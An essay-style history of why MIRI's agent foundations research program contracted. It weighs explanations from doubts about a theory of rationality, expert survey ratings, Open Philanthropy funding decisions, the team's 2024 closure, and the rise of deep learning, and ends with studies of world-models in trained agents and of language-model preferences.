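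Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, moved the argument from whether a theory of rationality exists to how precise it would be. A programmer can write *x* + *y* without thinking about how the processor adds numbers, because addition works almost without exception. Engineers can therefore build many layers of software on it. Shah doubted that a theory of rationality would ever be reliable enough to support that many layers.

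The wiki entry *Something like realism about rationality* breaks Shah's case into three claims. The first is that people can rarely use an imprecise theory to build something two or more levels above it. The second is that real AI systems are at least that far above any theory of embedded agents. The third is that such theories will always be imprecise. The entry's author guesses that Demski would deny the third claim, and that Soares and Yudkowsky would deny the first. The author also separates Shah from Ngo, since Ngo seemed to doubt that there was a theory to find, while Shah seemed to doubt that having one would help anyone align an AI system.

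Demski replied to Shah that safety does not require exact predictions. Computer security specialists rarely have an accurate model of their attackers, and instead look for an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Shah replied that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build, and that a theory of ideal agents is too far from such a system to supply them. This objection is harder to answer, because none of the results described above has yet given the builders of an AI system a short list of assumptions they could check.

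Another exchange was about whether messy brains are evidence against a simple theory of intelligence. One defender argued that a general account of planets can be much simpler than a full description of the Earth, so a general account of intelligence could be simple even though each brain is not. A critic answered that algorithms tend to get more complicated as they improve. For example, the schoolbook method of multiplying two large tables of numbers takes a number of steps that grows with the cube of their width, and the faster methods are much harder to describe. A theory that covers only the simple, slow way to be intelligent might explain little about the fast ways that real systems use.

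By 2026, Ngo had come to endorse something close to the view he had criticized, and he considered agent foundations the only part of alignment research that consistently aimed at deep scientific progress. When people say intelligence is too complicated for a theory like those in physics, he replies that most people would have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, though he grants that some subjects have stayed messy. His change of mind shows that people who know the field well can find either answer convincing, but it is not new evidence about minds.

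This doubt can have contributed to the contraction only outside MIRI. Soares and Yudkowsky never gave up the idea that minds have an understandable structure, so the doubt does not explain why they withdrew support. It may well explain why researchers like Shah worked on other things.

### Whether people are clever enough

Soares and Yudkowsky lost hope for a different reason. They believed that people should become smarter before attempting technical alignment. In MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Bourgon gave the example of running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, and said that hope for this plan varied within MIRI.

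Apart from difficulty, Soares also argued that the plan would make regulation easier. If governments halted AI development, officials would one day have to judge whether it was safe to resume, which would be very hard. Projects to improve human thinking carry much less risk, and it is easier to tell whether they have succeeded.

Readers of the update objected that brain copying looked decades away while dangerous AI might be only a few years off. Another reader doubted that even a kind person could be trusted after being copied, sped up and given vast power. If the first objection is right, advising people to wait for smarter researchers is in practice telling them to stop.

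This view gives a direct reason for MIRI's leaders to stop doing alignment research. But it applies to all technical alignment, so it cannot explain why they dropped agent foundations while still sponsoring other alignment work.

The team's own record is also a poor test of the view. People invented logical induction without AI help, but Soares and Yudkowsky could say that the remaining problems are harder. The theorem-proving AI systems of 2026 may offer a better test than another decade of human effort. Demski had been only somewhat more hopeful, agreeing in the exchange with Shah that a theory would probably not arrive in time to affect real AI systems. Demski worked on one anyway, seeing even less hope without it. Researchers can evidently keep working with very little optimism, so the loss of hope among MIRI's leaders mattered mainly because they controlled the budget.

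### How experts rated the problems

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how people outside the program saw it. The survey team invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure. Most of those invited had written notable papers on these subjects, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the broad categories they knew about and rated the areas within them from 1 to 5.

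To rate importance, respondents said how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of AI causing severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. To rate tractability, they said whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score and ranked 76 areas, leaving out 29 that had too few ratings.

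Decision theory came 53rd, with 10 people rating it, and embedded agency came 59th, with 11. The table compares them with four other areas.

| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Access control for AI models | 44 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 53 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 |
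| Embedded agency | 59 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 69 | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 |

The experts surveyed seem to have doubted that solving agent foundations problems would prevent much harm at least as much as they doubted that anyone could solve them. If they had thought the field vital but too hard, they would have rated it high for importance and low for tractability. They rated access control that way, with a gap of two points between the scores. For embedded agency the gap was less than half a point. Its tractability score was in roughly the lowest fifth, but so were the scores of several areas that engineers work on every day, and its importance score ranked nearly as low.

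Researchers also work on areas with low ratings. Feature and circuit analysis, which tries to identify which parts of a neural network carry out particular computations, ranked one place below embedded agency. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which uses one AI system's judgments to help train another, ranked ten places below. Both attracted far more people and money than agent foundations did.

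The exact ranks are not reliable. If one of the 11 respondents had rated embedded agency a point higher on both questions, it would have moved up three places. O'Brien and colleagues also warned that a two-year, $10 million test puts long-term research at a disadvantage, and this program is among the most long-term. Opinions from 2025 also cannot show what anyone believed in 2017. Still, about ten specialists who chose to rate theoretical work gave both subjects middling ratings, which is hard to reconcile with a general belief that the problems were hopeless.

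### Easier problems elsewhere

Difficulty can shrink a research program's share of the field even if nobody concludes that its problems are insoluble. The alignment researcher John Wentworth made this argument in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), which he called a postmortem. It opens with the story of a drunk who has lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see. Wentworth thought most alignment researchers were doing the same, choosing problems they could make progress on over problems that had to be solved for humanity to survive. He had hoped the field would settle on shared concepts and methods, as mature sciences do, but now considered that hope "basically dead".

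Nobody has to decide to abandon the hard problems for this to happen. A newcomer who picks an easier problem soon has results, which help them win a grant or a job and later train students, who take up similar problems. Someone who works on counterfactuals for three years may have no results, and so attract no one. After several rounds of this, the field is full of people working on the easier problems, even if all the original theorists are still at work.

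This explanation fits the numbers well. Agent foundations lost most of its share of the field while the number of theorists did not clearly fall, and the areas that grew fastest, such as evaluations, produce results that outsiders can understand. Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey praised research on evaluation methods for its many opportunities to make "measurable progress". But the same pattern would appear if newcomers went where AI companies were hiring, or if they thought evaluations mattered more. The survey gives some support to the second possibility, because respondents rated the evaluation of deceptive AI at 4.75 for importance, well above embedded agency.

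Wentworth would reply that people who avoid a hard problem always find a reason, and will find another if someone refutes the first. This makes his account hard to test, because any argument for easier work counts as a sign of avoidance. One reader objected that if Wentworth were right, he should be able to convince the reader's friends that their research was doomed, and that he almost certainly could not. An organizer of a theoretical alignment conference that Wentworth had praised also thought he went too far. The organizer found some of the work Wentworth dismissed exciting, and considered research on supervising AI systems vitally important.

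Critics have made the same charge against theory. The self-described outsider who replied to Altair's *Agent foundations* was half-tempted to call all non-prosaic alignment work "streetlighting". On this view, theorists study toy models because they can prove things about them, and the mathematics makes their claims about real AI systems look more rigorous than they are. Ngo has described a similar pattern in machine learning, where for years most reinforcement learning theorists studied problems small enough for every situation to fit in a table, because the proofs were easier. Agent foundations researchers likewise made the most progress on questions about belief, where they could prove theorems, and the least on corrigibility, where they could not.

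A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* suggested that Wentworth had left out MIRI's own history as a cause. In the commenter's view, MIRI had created and promoted agent foundations, so when it "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed. If so, newcomers avoided the subject because its founders seemed to have tried it and failed, whether or not the newcomers had looked at the problems themselves.

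The two accounts imply different timing for the decline. If easier problems drew people away, the share of agent foundations should have fallen steadily from the time the field began to grow, well before anyone at MIRI sounded pessimistic. If MIRI's pessimism drove them away, the fall should have sped up after Soares's announcement in December 2020 and Yudkowsky's essay of April 2022. The annual surveys began too late to show which happened. The size of the gap suggests that Wentworth's account explains most of the change. MIRI's pessimism more likely influenced the few people already considering agent foundations.

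## The explanation that money and luck ran short

Newcomers to a field also choose problems based on what they can get paid to work on. According to this explanation, agent foundations shrank because donors gave it too little while the alignment field was young, and it stayed small as better-funded work grew. Richard Ngo made the fullest case for this view in a history of the field in August 2026. Ngo now works on agent foundations and admits that the argument suits him, though he dismissed the subject for his first five years in AI safety.

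### A funder that followed prestige

Ngo aims most of his criticism at Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, and at Holden Karnofsky, its executive director. Karnofsky first heard MIRI's arguments about AI risk in 2007 and did not take them seriously. He later said this was mainly because MIRI lacked endorsements from people with relevant expertise. He changed his mind after prominent people, including some machine-learning researchers, praised Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grant in 2015.

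Ngo thinks Karnofsky should have learned from this that reputation is a poor guide to who is right about AI. MIRI had been right early and without endorsements, so a funder willing to make long-shot bets should have given it more than it could spend. Karnofsky instead sent most of the money to universities and to OpenAI. MIRI got enough to keep going but not to grow with the field it had founded, and became a niche within it. Ngo adds that one funder controlled so much of the money that its taste changed what people meant by "alignment".

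If Ngo is right, MIRI could have used more money than it got, and the funder limited its support for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the research. The funder published enough about its grants for readers to check both points.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, after an unusually long review. MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially good, all from the agent foundations agenda. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favor work by newer staff, to learn what additional hires might contribute. The selection also left out older work that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, who was now one of Open Philanthropy's advisers.

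| Result | Authors | Outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-producing reflection for higher-order logic | Fallenstein, Kumar | 1 |
| Optimal predictors (draft) | Kosoy | 2 |
| Inductive coherence | Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski, Soares | 2 |
| Online learning with unbounded delays | Garrabrant, Soares, Taylor | 2 |
| Logical induction (not yet written up) | Garrabrant and colleagues | none |

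The first paper is about how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. The other four results are about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing to settle.

The funder had four technical advisers, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each written paper. It also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. None of these outsiders saw the work on logical induction, because MIRI had asked for confidentiality. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, reviewed it based on a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer. Staff and advisers then spent a full day discussing what they had read.

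Most reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Kosoy's draft got very mixed reviews. The paper by Fallenstein and Kumar did best, and one reviewer thought that fairly few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI.

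The funder had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because it doubted the research. It gave the smaller sum partly because MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did, and had been among the first to describe the alignment problem in detail. The funder's staff were also unsure of their verdict, and thought that if the research was better than it looked, few traditional donors would pay for it. Part of the money was a "participation grant", which repaid MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

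The funder also had reservations unrelated to the papers. MIRI had little contact with universities, and only one of its staff, the recently hired Jessica Taylor, had much practical experience of machine learning. The funder thought MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. It could see a case for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI".

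The funder seems to have considered more than institutional prestige. Its advisers took AI risk seriously and read the papers, and Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. But the review was a limited test, partly because the outside reviewers never saw the program's best result. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not the work was good, without more discussion than they had time for. That prediction could excuse any bad review, but events the following year gave it some support.

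### How the grants grew

In 2017 Dewey explained why he was still reluctant to expand the research. Assuming little other alignment research existed, he put the chance that a mature theory would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20%. He lowered the figure to about 10% because other approaches looked better to him.

One of Dewey's reasons was that few AI researchers had become advocates for the work. Ngo takes this to mean that Dewey was deferring to people who did not yet worry about advanced AI. This is only partly fair, because Dewey gave the most weight to the funder's own advisers, who did worry about it. He also knew that a lack of advocates can be misleading. He believed that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy even though few professional philosophers championed it, and he blamed their silence on social dynamics and poor communication. He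 did not make the same allowance for the rest of the program, because he had no comparable group of experts who had studied it closely and liked it.

Ngo's charge fits another of Dewey's arguments better. Dewey expected most of the value of the funder's technical grants to come from bringing more people who understood machine learning into AI safety. Research that AI researchers did not admire would attract fewer of them, however good it was. But he also noted that other donors were likely to neglect the work and that MIRI could use new money quickly. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size.

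The funder still more than doubled its yearly support in October 2017. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, the new grant was $3.75 million over three years, and one of the main reasons was a very positive review of logical induction by someone who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning. The staff had also made several other grants by then, so they worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. They remained skeptical of the research overall. The large influence of a single admirer with the right standing is some of the best evidence for Ngo's view.

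According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the grant of $1.25 million a year was half of what MIRI conservatively estimated it could usefully spend from 2018 to 2020. Other donors had to provide the rest, because Open Philanthropy usually avoided paying more than half of an organization's costs. It was open to giving more if MIRI could use the money well and raise more elsewhere.

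MIRI had also told the funder in 2016 how much money it could use. Soares said that with a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would spend no extra time on fundraising. That budget would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers and other staff, and anything beyond it would go into prizes for solving open problems. MIRI could therefore have used an extra million or two a year, and Ngo is right that the funder could easily have paid it. But MIRI did not plan to become a large research institute, even if the money had been available.

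The grants kept growing. In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million over two years, and in 2020 it gave $7.7 million, also over two years. A committee set both amounts by combining its members' judgments. MIRI (2020) announced the second grant as its largest to date. With money still to come from the 2019 grant, MIRI expected $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy, or roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021. That was almost three times the yearly sum the funder had refused in 2016. Eight months after the announcement, Soares wrote that the 2017 research push had largely failed.

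### The grants of 2017 side by side

Ngo compares what Open Philanthropy gave in 2017 to MIRI ($3.75 million), to groups affiliated with universities (almost $10 million), and to OpenAI ($30 million). The funder's grant pages support his totals. Open Philanthropy (2017) describes the OpenAI grant as $10 million a year for three years, and seven university grants add up to about $9.4 million.

However, much of the university money paid for other subjects. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave $2.0 million to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which mainly studied strategy for avoiding human extinction. It gave $1.5 million for research on law and policy, according to its *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*. It also gave $0.3 million for a project at Yale on the global politics of AI and $0.4 million to a charity that supplied contractors and part-time staff to an AI safety center at Berkeley.

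That leaves three large grants for technical research, all from Open Philanthropy. The largest, described in *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017), supported Yoshua Bengio and other professors in Montreal. Another, described in *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*, funded a project at Berkeley, and the third supported Percy Liang and three graduate students at Stanford. All three ran for four years, so the yearly figures give a fairer comparison with MIRI.

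| Recipient | Total | Years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million | 3 | $10 million |
| MIRI | $3.75 million | 3 | $1.25 million |
| Montreal | $2.4 million | 4 | $0.6 million |
| UC Berkeley | $1.45 million | 4 | $0.36 million |
| Stanford | $1.34 million | 4 | $0.33 million |

MIRI got about as much each year as the three university projects combined. Ngo's comparison for 2016 also looks different when the grants are compared per year. He says that Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley got ten times as much as MIRI, and the news report *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* puts the center's grant at $5.5 million. But the funder did not renew that grant until 2021. If the money was meant to last until then, it came to about $1.1 million a year, roughly twice MIRI's $500,000. The renewal was for $12 million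 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, or $2.4 million a year, well below what MIRI got in 2020.

OpenAI is the exception, receiving eight times as much a year as MIRI. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), the critic Benjamin Hoffman wrote that the $30 million grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. He thought the funder and OpenAI were mainly lending each other credibility. Ngo calculates that the grant made up over a fifth of all the donations OpenAI ever received, based on a press report of $133 million in total donations.

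Open Philanthropy gave a different reason for the size of the grant. It wanted influence over an organization that might build very powerful AI, and Karnofsky joined the board of OpenAI, then a nonprofit, as part of the deal. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, not from the research the money would fund, so the grant does not mean that anyone thought OpenAI's safety research was eight times as valuable as MIRI's. But Open Philanthropy was willing to "invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact", and by the same reasoning Dewey's 10% might have justified a larger grant to MIRI.

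Personal ties may have mattered as much as prestige. Amodei and Christiano, who had helped judge MIRI's papers, were working at OpenAI by the time it received its grant. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The funder disclosed all this, and nothing in its account suggests that the two advisers judged MIRI unfairly. But these ties meant that a small circle of friends and colleagues had a great deal of influence over which kinds of alignment research got money.

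The Montreal grant supports Ngo more directly. Some of the funder's advisers had reservations about Bengio's research plan too, but Open Philanthropy was "not especially concerned", because it expected researchers in a new field to disagree. It valued Bengio's lab because it was one of the best in the world and trained talented students. It gave Bengio the full amount he said he could use. It had given MIRI a third of the sum under discussion, mainly because of doubts about the research.

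### Whether a solvent institute can be short of money

MIRI's accounts make it hard to blame a lack of money for what happened there. The figures below come from the 2016 review, MIRI's updates and two websites that publish data from nonprofits' tax filings.

| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.6 million | $1.65 million |
| 2020 | not given | $7.7 million |
| 2021 | $25.6 million | $6.8 million |
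| 2022 | not given | $5.4 million |
| 2024 | $1.5 million | $6.5 million |

Agent foundations lost its place as MIRI's main work between 2015 and 2020, while the institute's spending more than quadrupled. MIRI's reserves also grew, from about $2.5 million in 2016 to $16 million at the end of 2024.

The biggest year was 2021, when Intellispect puts MIRI's income at nearly four times its spending. Open Philanthropy cannot have supplied most of that income, because even if MIRI counted the whole 2020 grant towards 2021, about $18 million came from other sources. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* says Open Philanthropy had given just over $14.7 million by July 2022, and grants made up to 2020 account for all of that. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists other major donors, including the Thiel Foundation, the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn and an anonymous cryptocurrency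 investor.

In 2024, the year MIRI closed the team, it spent about $5 million more than it took in, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. But it still had $16.5 million in assets and only $1.25 million in liabilities. Its income was low partly because it had not run a fundraiser since 2019. It was planning one in April 2024, when its staff was growing again, but dropped the plan because it already had more in reserve than it usually did when it asked for money.

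MIRI could have afforded to keep the team. Judging by the 2016 figures, each additional researcher would have cost $250,000 to $375,000 a year, so five would have cost $1.25 million to $1.9 million, before inflation. In late 2024 MIRI expected to increase its yearly spending by $0.9 million to $1.4 million, mostly to hire people for communications and policy. Its leaders had lost hope in the theory work, and the team lost its funding as a result of their decision to close it.

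After MIRI changed its strategy, it worried about funding for its new policy work rather than for theory. In 2024, it did not know whether the people who had funded its alignment research would also pay for work on policy.

Ngo could reply that the damage was done by then. He cites a later remark by Yudkowsky that it was a huge mistake not to spend more on alignment when the field was "small and weird and unproven", and that later money could not repair the harm. The grant the funder refused in 2016 would have paid for 8 to 12 years of researchers' time. In a program this small, that time could have produced several more results like logical induction, or another senior researcher able to train others.

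More money for MIRI might also have funded work other than agent foundations. Wei Dai, the inventor of updateless decision theory, objected to Ngo that MIRI had once planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team. MIRI may still have been planning this in 2016, in which case extra money would have funded that plan. Ngo answered that the plan would have failed harmlessly, because its first step was to solve agent foundations. But MIRI moved its main effort to other research in 2017 without waiting for a solution, so much of any extra money would probably have gone to that research.

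A more generous funder would not have preserved the program's share of the field either. At 2016 rates, the 100 researchers needed to keep even a third of the field would have cost $25 million to $37.5 million a year, but MIRI had said it could use at most $4 million before turning to prizes. Much of the growth elsewhere also came from AI companies, which hired people to work on their own products and did not depend on charity.

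The funder's opinion may have done more harm than its refusal to pay. It chose the size of the 2016 grant to send a signal, and it published the comparison with an unsupervised graduate student. Young researchers who read that had good reason to work on something else, and donors had good reason to give elsewhere. No one has measured how many people it discouraged.

### What would count as bad luck

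Almost any failure can be put down to bad luck, so the term needs a checkable definition. A program is exposed to bad luck if losing one donor or one or two people would mostly stop it. It has bad luck if such a loss happens for reasons unrelated to how the research is going.

MIRI was vulnerable to losing Open Philanthropy's funding. Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget from 2017 and about 60% by 2020, which was more than its own guideline allowed. But MIRI did not lose this funding in time to cause the contraction. Open Philanthropy increased its support in 2017, 2019 and 2020, and other donors then gave MIRI more than it could spend.

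The program depended even more on a few people. Seven authors wrote the four finished or draft papers in the 2016 review, and Garrabrant, Fallenstein and Soares each worked on two of them. Taylor left MIRI in 2017, Soares had given up technical research by 2023, and Garrabrant and Demski lost their jobs with the closure in 2024. Of these losses, Taylor's departure could most easily have been bad luck, but it came just as MIRI was changing direction. It probably did more harm to MIRI's separate machine-learning agenda than to agent foundations, because Taylor was the only researcher with much machine-learning experience.

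Losing the support of Soares and Yudkowsky mattered most. The program was fragile because it could not survive two people changing their minds, as a program with several independent backers could have. But Soares and Yudkowsky changed their minds because AI was advancing quickly and theory was not, which was not bad luck by the definition above.

### Money after the closure

Money did become a problem once the researchers had left MIRI. Supporters set up AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, and applied on behalf of several of them to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another backer of AI safety work. The fund gave only relatively small amounts, and the researchers kept applying for grants separately. The American branch of ALTER, a nonprofit based in Israel, supported work on infra-Bayesianism, but nobody offered to host the former MIRI team as a group.

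In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski appealed for donations. The highest monthly pledge on offer was at first $50, and a reader calculated that Demski would need hundreds of supporters at that level to earn a salary. Someone soon signed up for a new $500 level. Other readers urged Demski to add levels of $1,000 and $5,000, arguing that donors could not choose a level that wasn't offered. Demski did not expect donations to become a main source of income, but would have preferred them to repeatedly justifying the research in grant applications.

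The money explanation fits this period best. Well-known researchers wanted to continue, and a few million dollars would have kept them together for two years. The lack of an organization for a large donor to fund may have been part of the problem. Demski's experience suggests that the shortage of money took time away from research and kept the group apart. The shortage prolonged the contraction but did not start it.

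The funder that had been cautious in 2016 provided the money that brought them back together. In 2026 Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which took six weeks to arrange from the first conversation. The base amount is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The total is about 11 times what the same funder had given MIRI by 2022.

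Only part of this pays for agent foundations, and neither organization has said how much. Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up many kinds of alignment research, including experiments on existing models, and will pass a small part of the base amount to other groups. The agent foundations team, one of several, started with Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. Gillen plans to add experienced researchers soon and junior ones later. The team's first projects are on concepts, trust between agents and better foundations for game theory.

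Coefficient Giving has not said that it changed its mind about MIRI's old agenda. Resolution based its case on newer reasons, arguing that AI systems can now do useful theoretical work and that nonprofits need far more money to keep up with AI companies. A funder could accept both arguments and still hold Dewey's 2017 view.

The new team is at least as vulnerable to losing support as the old one was. Coefficient Giving once paid about 60% of MIRI's costs and is currently Resolution's only funder, though Resolution hopes to attract others once it has results. Like the old team, the new one works inside an organization with other priorities. Before joining, Gillen worried that Resolution's work on automating research might make AI more capable, and wrote that the team was not endorsing everything else Resolution did.

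## The explanation that deep learning made idealized agents irrelevant

Another explanation for why agent foundations shrank is that deep learning produced AI systems that look nothing like the idealized agents MIRI studied. The systems Resolution plans to use for its research are neural networks of this kind. To train a large network, a program adjusts billions of numbers until the network's outputs score well. Nobody writes down the network's beliefs, its goals or its rule for choosing. On this account, the theory of idealized agents described nothing that anyone was building, so researchers moved to the systems that existed.

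Today's AI came from deep learning, but people disagree about whether theories of idealized agents reveal anything about trained networks. Researchers have begun to test this.

### The argument for prosaic alignment

In November 2016, Paul Christiano argued for working on neural networks. He had helped write several agent foundations papers, so he is an example of a researcher who moved to other work. He asked what would follow if people built artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can, from existing methods without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He called such a system prosaic AGI.

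Christiano put the chance of this above 10% and thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behavior, might one day produce a program that runs a company to maximize profit, because profit is easy to measure. But nobody had a ready way to train it to act in the shareholders' real interests.

He didn't think researchers had to wait until they knew exactly what AGI would look like. If the most likely design has a 25% chance of being the one people use, researchers can bet on it, and knowing the right design in advance would speed up their work by at most a factor of four.

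Christiano also expected the research to be useful even if it failed. Strong evidence that nobody could align prosaic AGI would give people a reason to coordinate to avoid building it. Some MIRI researchers already believed that aligning it was probably infeasible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. He thought they couldn't be confident of that, because showing that a problem has no solution requires ruling out every possible solution, just as showing that a computer system is secure requires ruling out every possible attack.

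Ngo (2026) writes in *What just happened?* that Christiano's prediction has proved right, since AI has come much closer to AGI without anyone having to learn anything fundamentally new about intelligence. But Ngo thinks the research strategy Christiano also proposed did less well. Christiano and others meant training on human feedback to be a first step toward ways of supervising systems more capable than people. In Ngo's view, the next step never really came, and the training mostly made AI products better.

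This explanation fits the dates better for the field as a whole than for MIRI. In 2019, Jan Leike told the safety team at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, that scaling up existing methods might soon lead to AGI. Ngo, who worked there, recalls that Shane Legg, one of the company's founders, was almost the only other person there who was sympathetic to the idea. If even DeepMind's researchers doubted that larger networks would be enough, most people probably changed their minds later, as language models improved. MIRI had already moved its main effort away from agent foundations in 2017. Its researchers also thought the success of neural networks made a theory of intelligence more urgent rather than irrelevant, because they believed nobody could align a network without understanding intelligence.

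### Three assumptions about advanced AI

A critic in a 2026 online discussion described the mismatch more precisely. In the critic's view, agent foundations research before language models had assumed three things:

- Beliefs and decisions are separable, so someone could take out an AI system's decision process and connect it to a different world-model.
- The decision process is simple enough for people to understand, and much shorter to write down than the world-model.
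- As systems become more powerful, their decision processes converge on an ideal theory that people can state briefly.

The critic thought language models had refuted all three. A language model's knowledge and its way of deciding are mixed together in one network. It learns concepts such as "hypothesis" and "causality" during training, and these are as tangled as everything else it learns. Larger models are harder to understand and show no sign of converging on a simple decision theory.

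The expected-utility formula has the structure the critic described, since one short rule combines separate beliefs and values. But some of MIRI's researchers never expected real systems to look like this. Soares has written that the first minds people make will by default be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess", with no clearly separate goal. The list describes the theorists' mathematical models better than their forecasts. Still, if the assumptions are badly wrong about real AI, results that depend on them may not apply to it.

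### World-models inside trained agents

It was once unclear whether trained agents have world-models at all. Some AI researchers hoped to avoid modeling the world by training systems to act well directly. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can reach a wide range of distant goals must contain a world-model.

Their method is to offer an agent two incompatible ways to succeed and see which it tries. A maintenance robot, for example, might either fix a broken machine or find an engineer. If the robot is competent, its choice shows which plan is more likely to work. An observer who varies the alternatives can work out the probability of each event in the robot's world, much as a bookmaker can learn what customers believe from the bets they accept.

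Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, and P′ the observer's estimate. The agent can handle goals with up to *n* steps, and its chance of reaching any of them is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. Then:

|P′ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

If an agent does at least 90% as well as the best possible one on goals of 11 steps, an observer can use its choices to estimate the probability of an event with a 50% chance to within 24 percentage points. With goals of 101 steps, the error is at most about 7 points. An agent that only cares about the next moment doesn't need a world-model, and Richens and colleagues proved that observers can learn nothing about the probabilities from its choices.

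They tested a simpler version of the method on agents in a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the world's rules with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The proof covers only worlds the agent can fully observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their world, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct a model.

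These theorems do not establish separability. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent's behavior contains the information in a world-model, but not that the agent uses the world-model for planning or that it sits in one part of the network where someone could remove it. The critic can accept the theorem and still say that beliefs and decisions are too mixed to separate.

A dispute about reasoning models raised the same issue for goals. Rohin Shah had argued that trained networks probably don't contain an explicit search for ways to reach a goal, because rules of thumb use computation more efficiently. After OpenAI released its o-series models, which reason at length before answering, a commenter objected that such systems seem to try many lines of thought and keep the best ones, and that changing the prompt or the way answers are scored could redirect the whole process.

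Shah agreed that people can redirect these systems, as they could earlier chatbots. But he thought this was very different from finding a goal inside the network and replacing it. If a new prompt could still redirect a superintelligent system, he said, alignment would turn out not to be a problem. So in current models the goal is separable in the limited sense that users can supply a new one, but users can't infer from this what the network will do when its training and its instructions conflict.

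### Preferences that a formula can predict

An idealized agent's choices follow from a single utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models many pairs of these events and asked which event in each pair the model preferred, swapping the order to allow for any bias toward the first option.

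They gave each event an average utility μ and a variance σ², and assumed that a model prefers event *x* to event *y* with probability

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average utilities differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should pick the better event about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three options. The largest models produced cycles less than 1% of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as expected-utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility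 option more than 60% of the time.

This supports simplicity and convergence, since a short formula predicted many choices and predicted them better as models grew. But a model that ranks events doesn't necessarily have a goal. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models work harder for results they rank highly.

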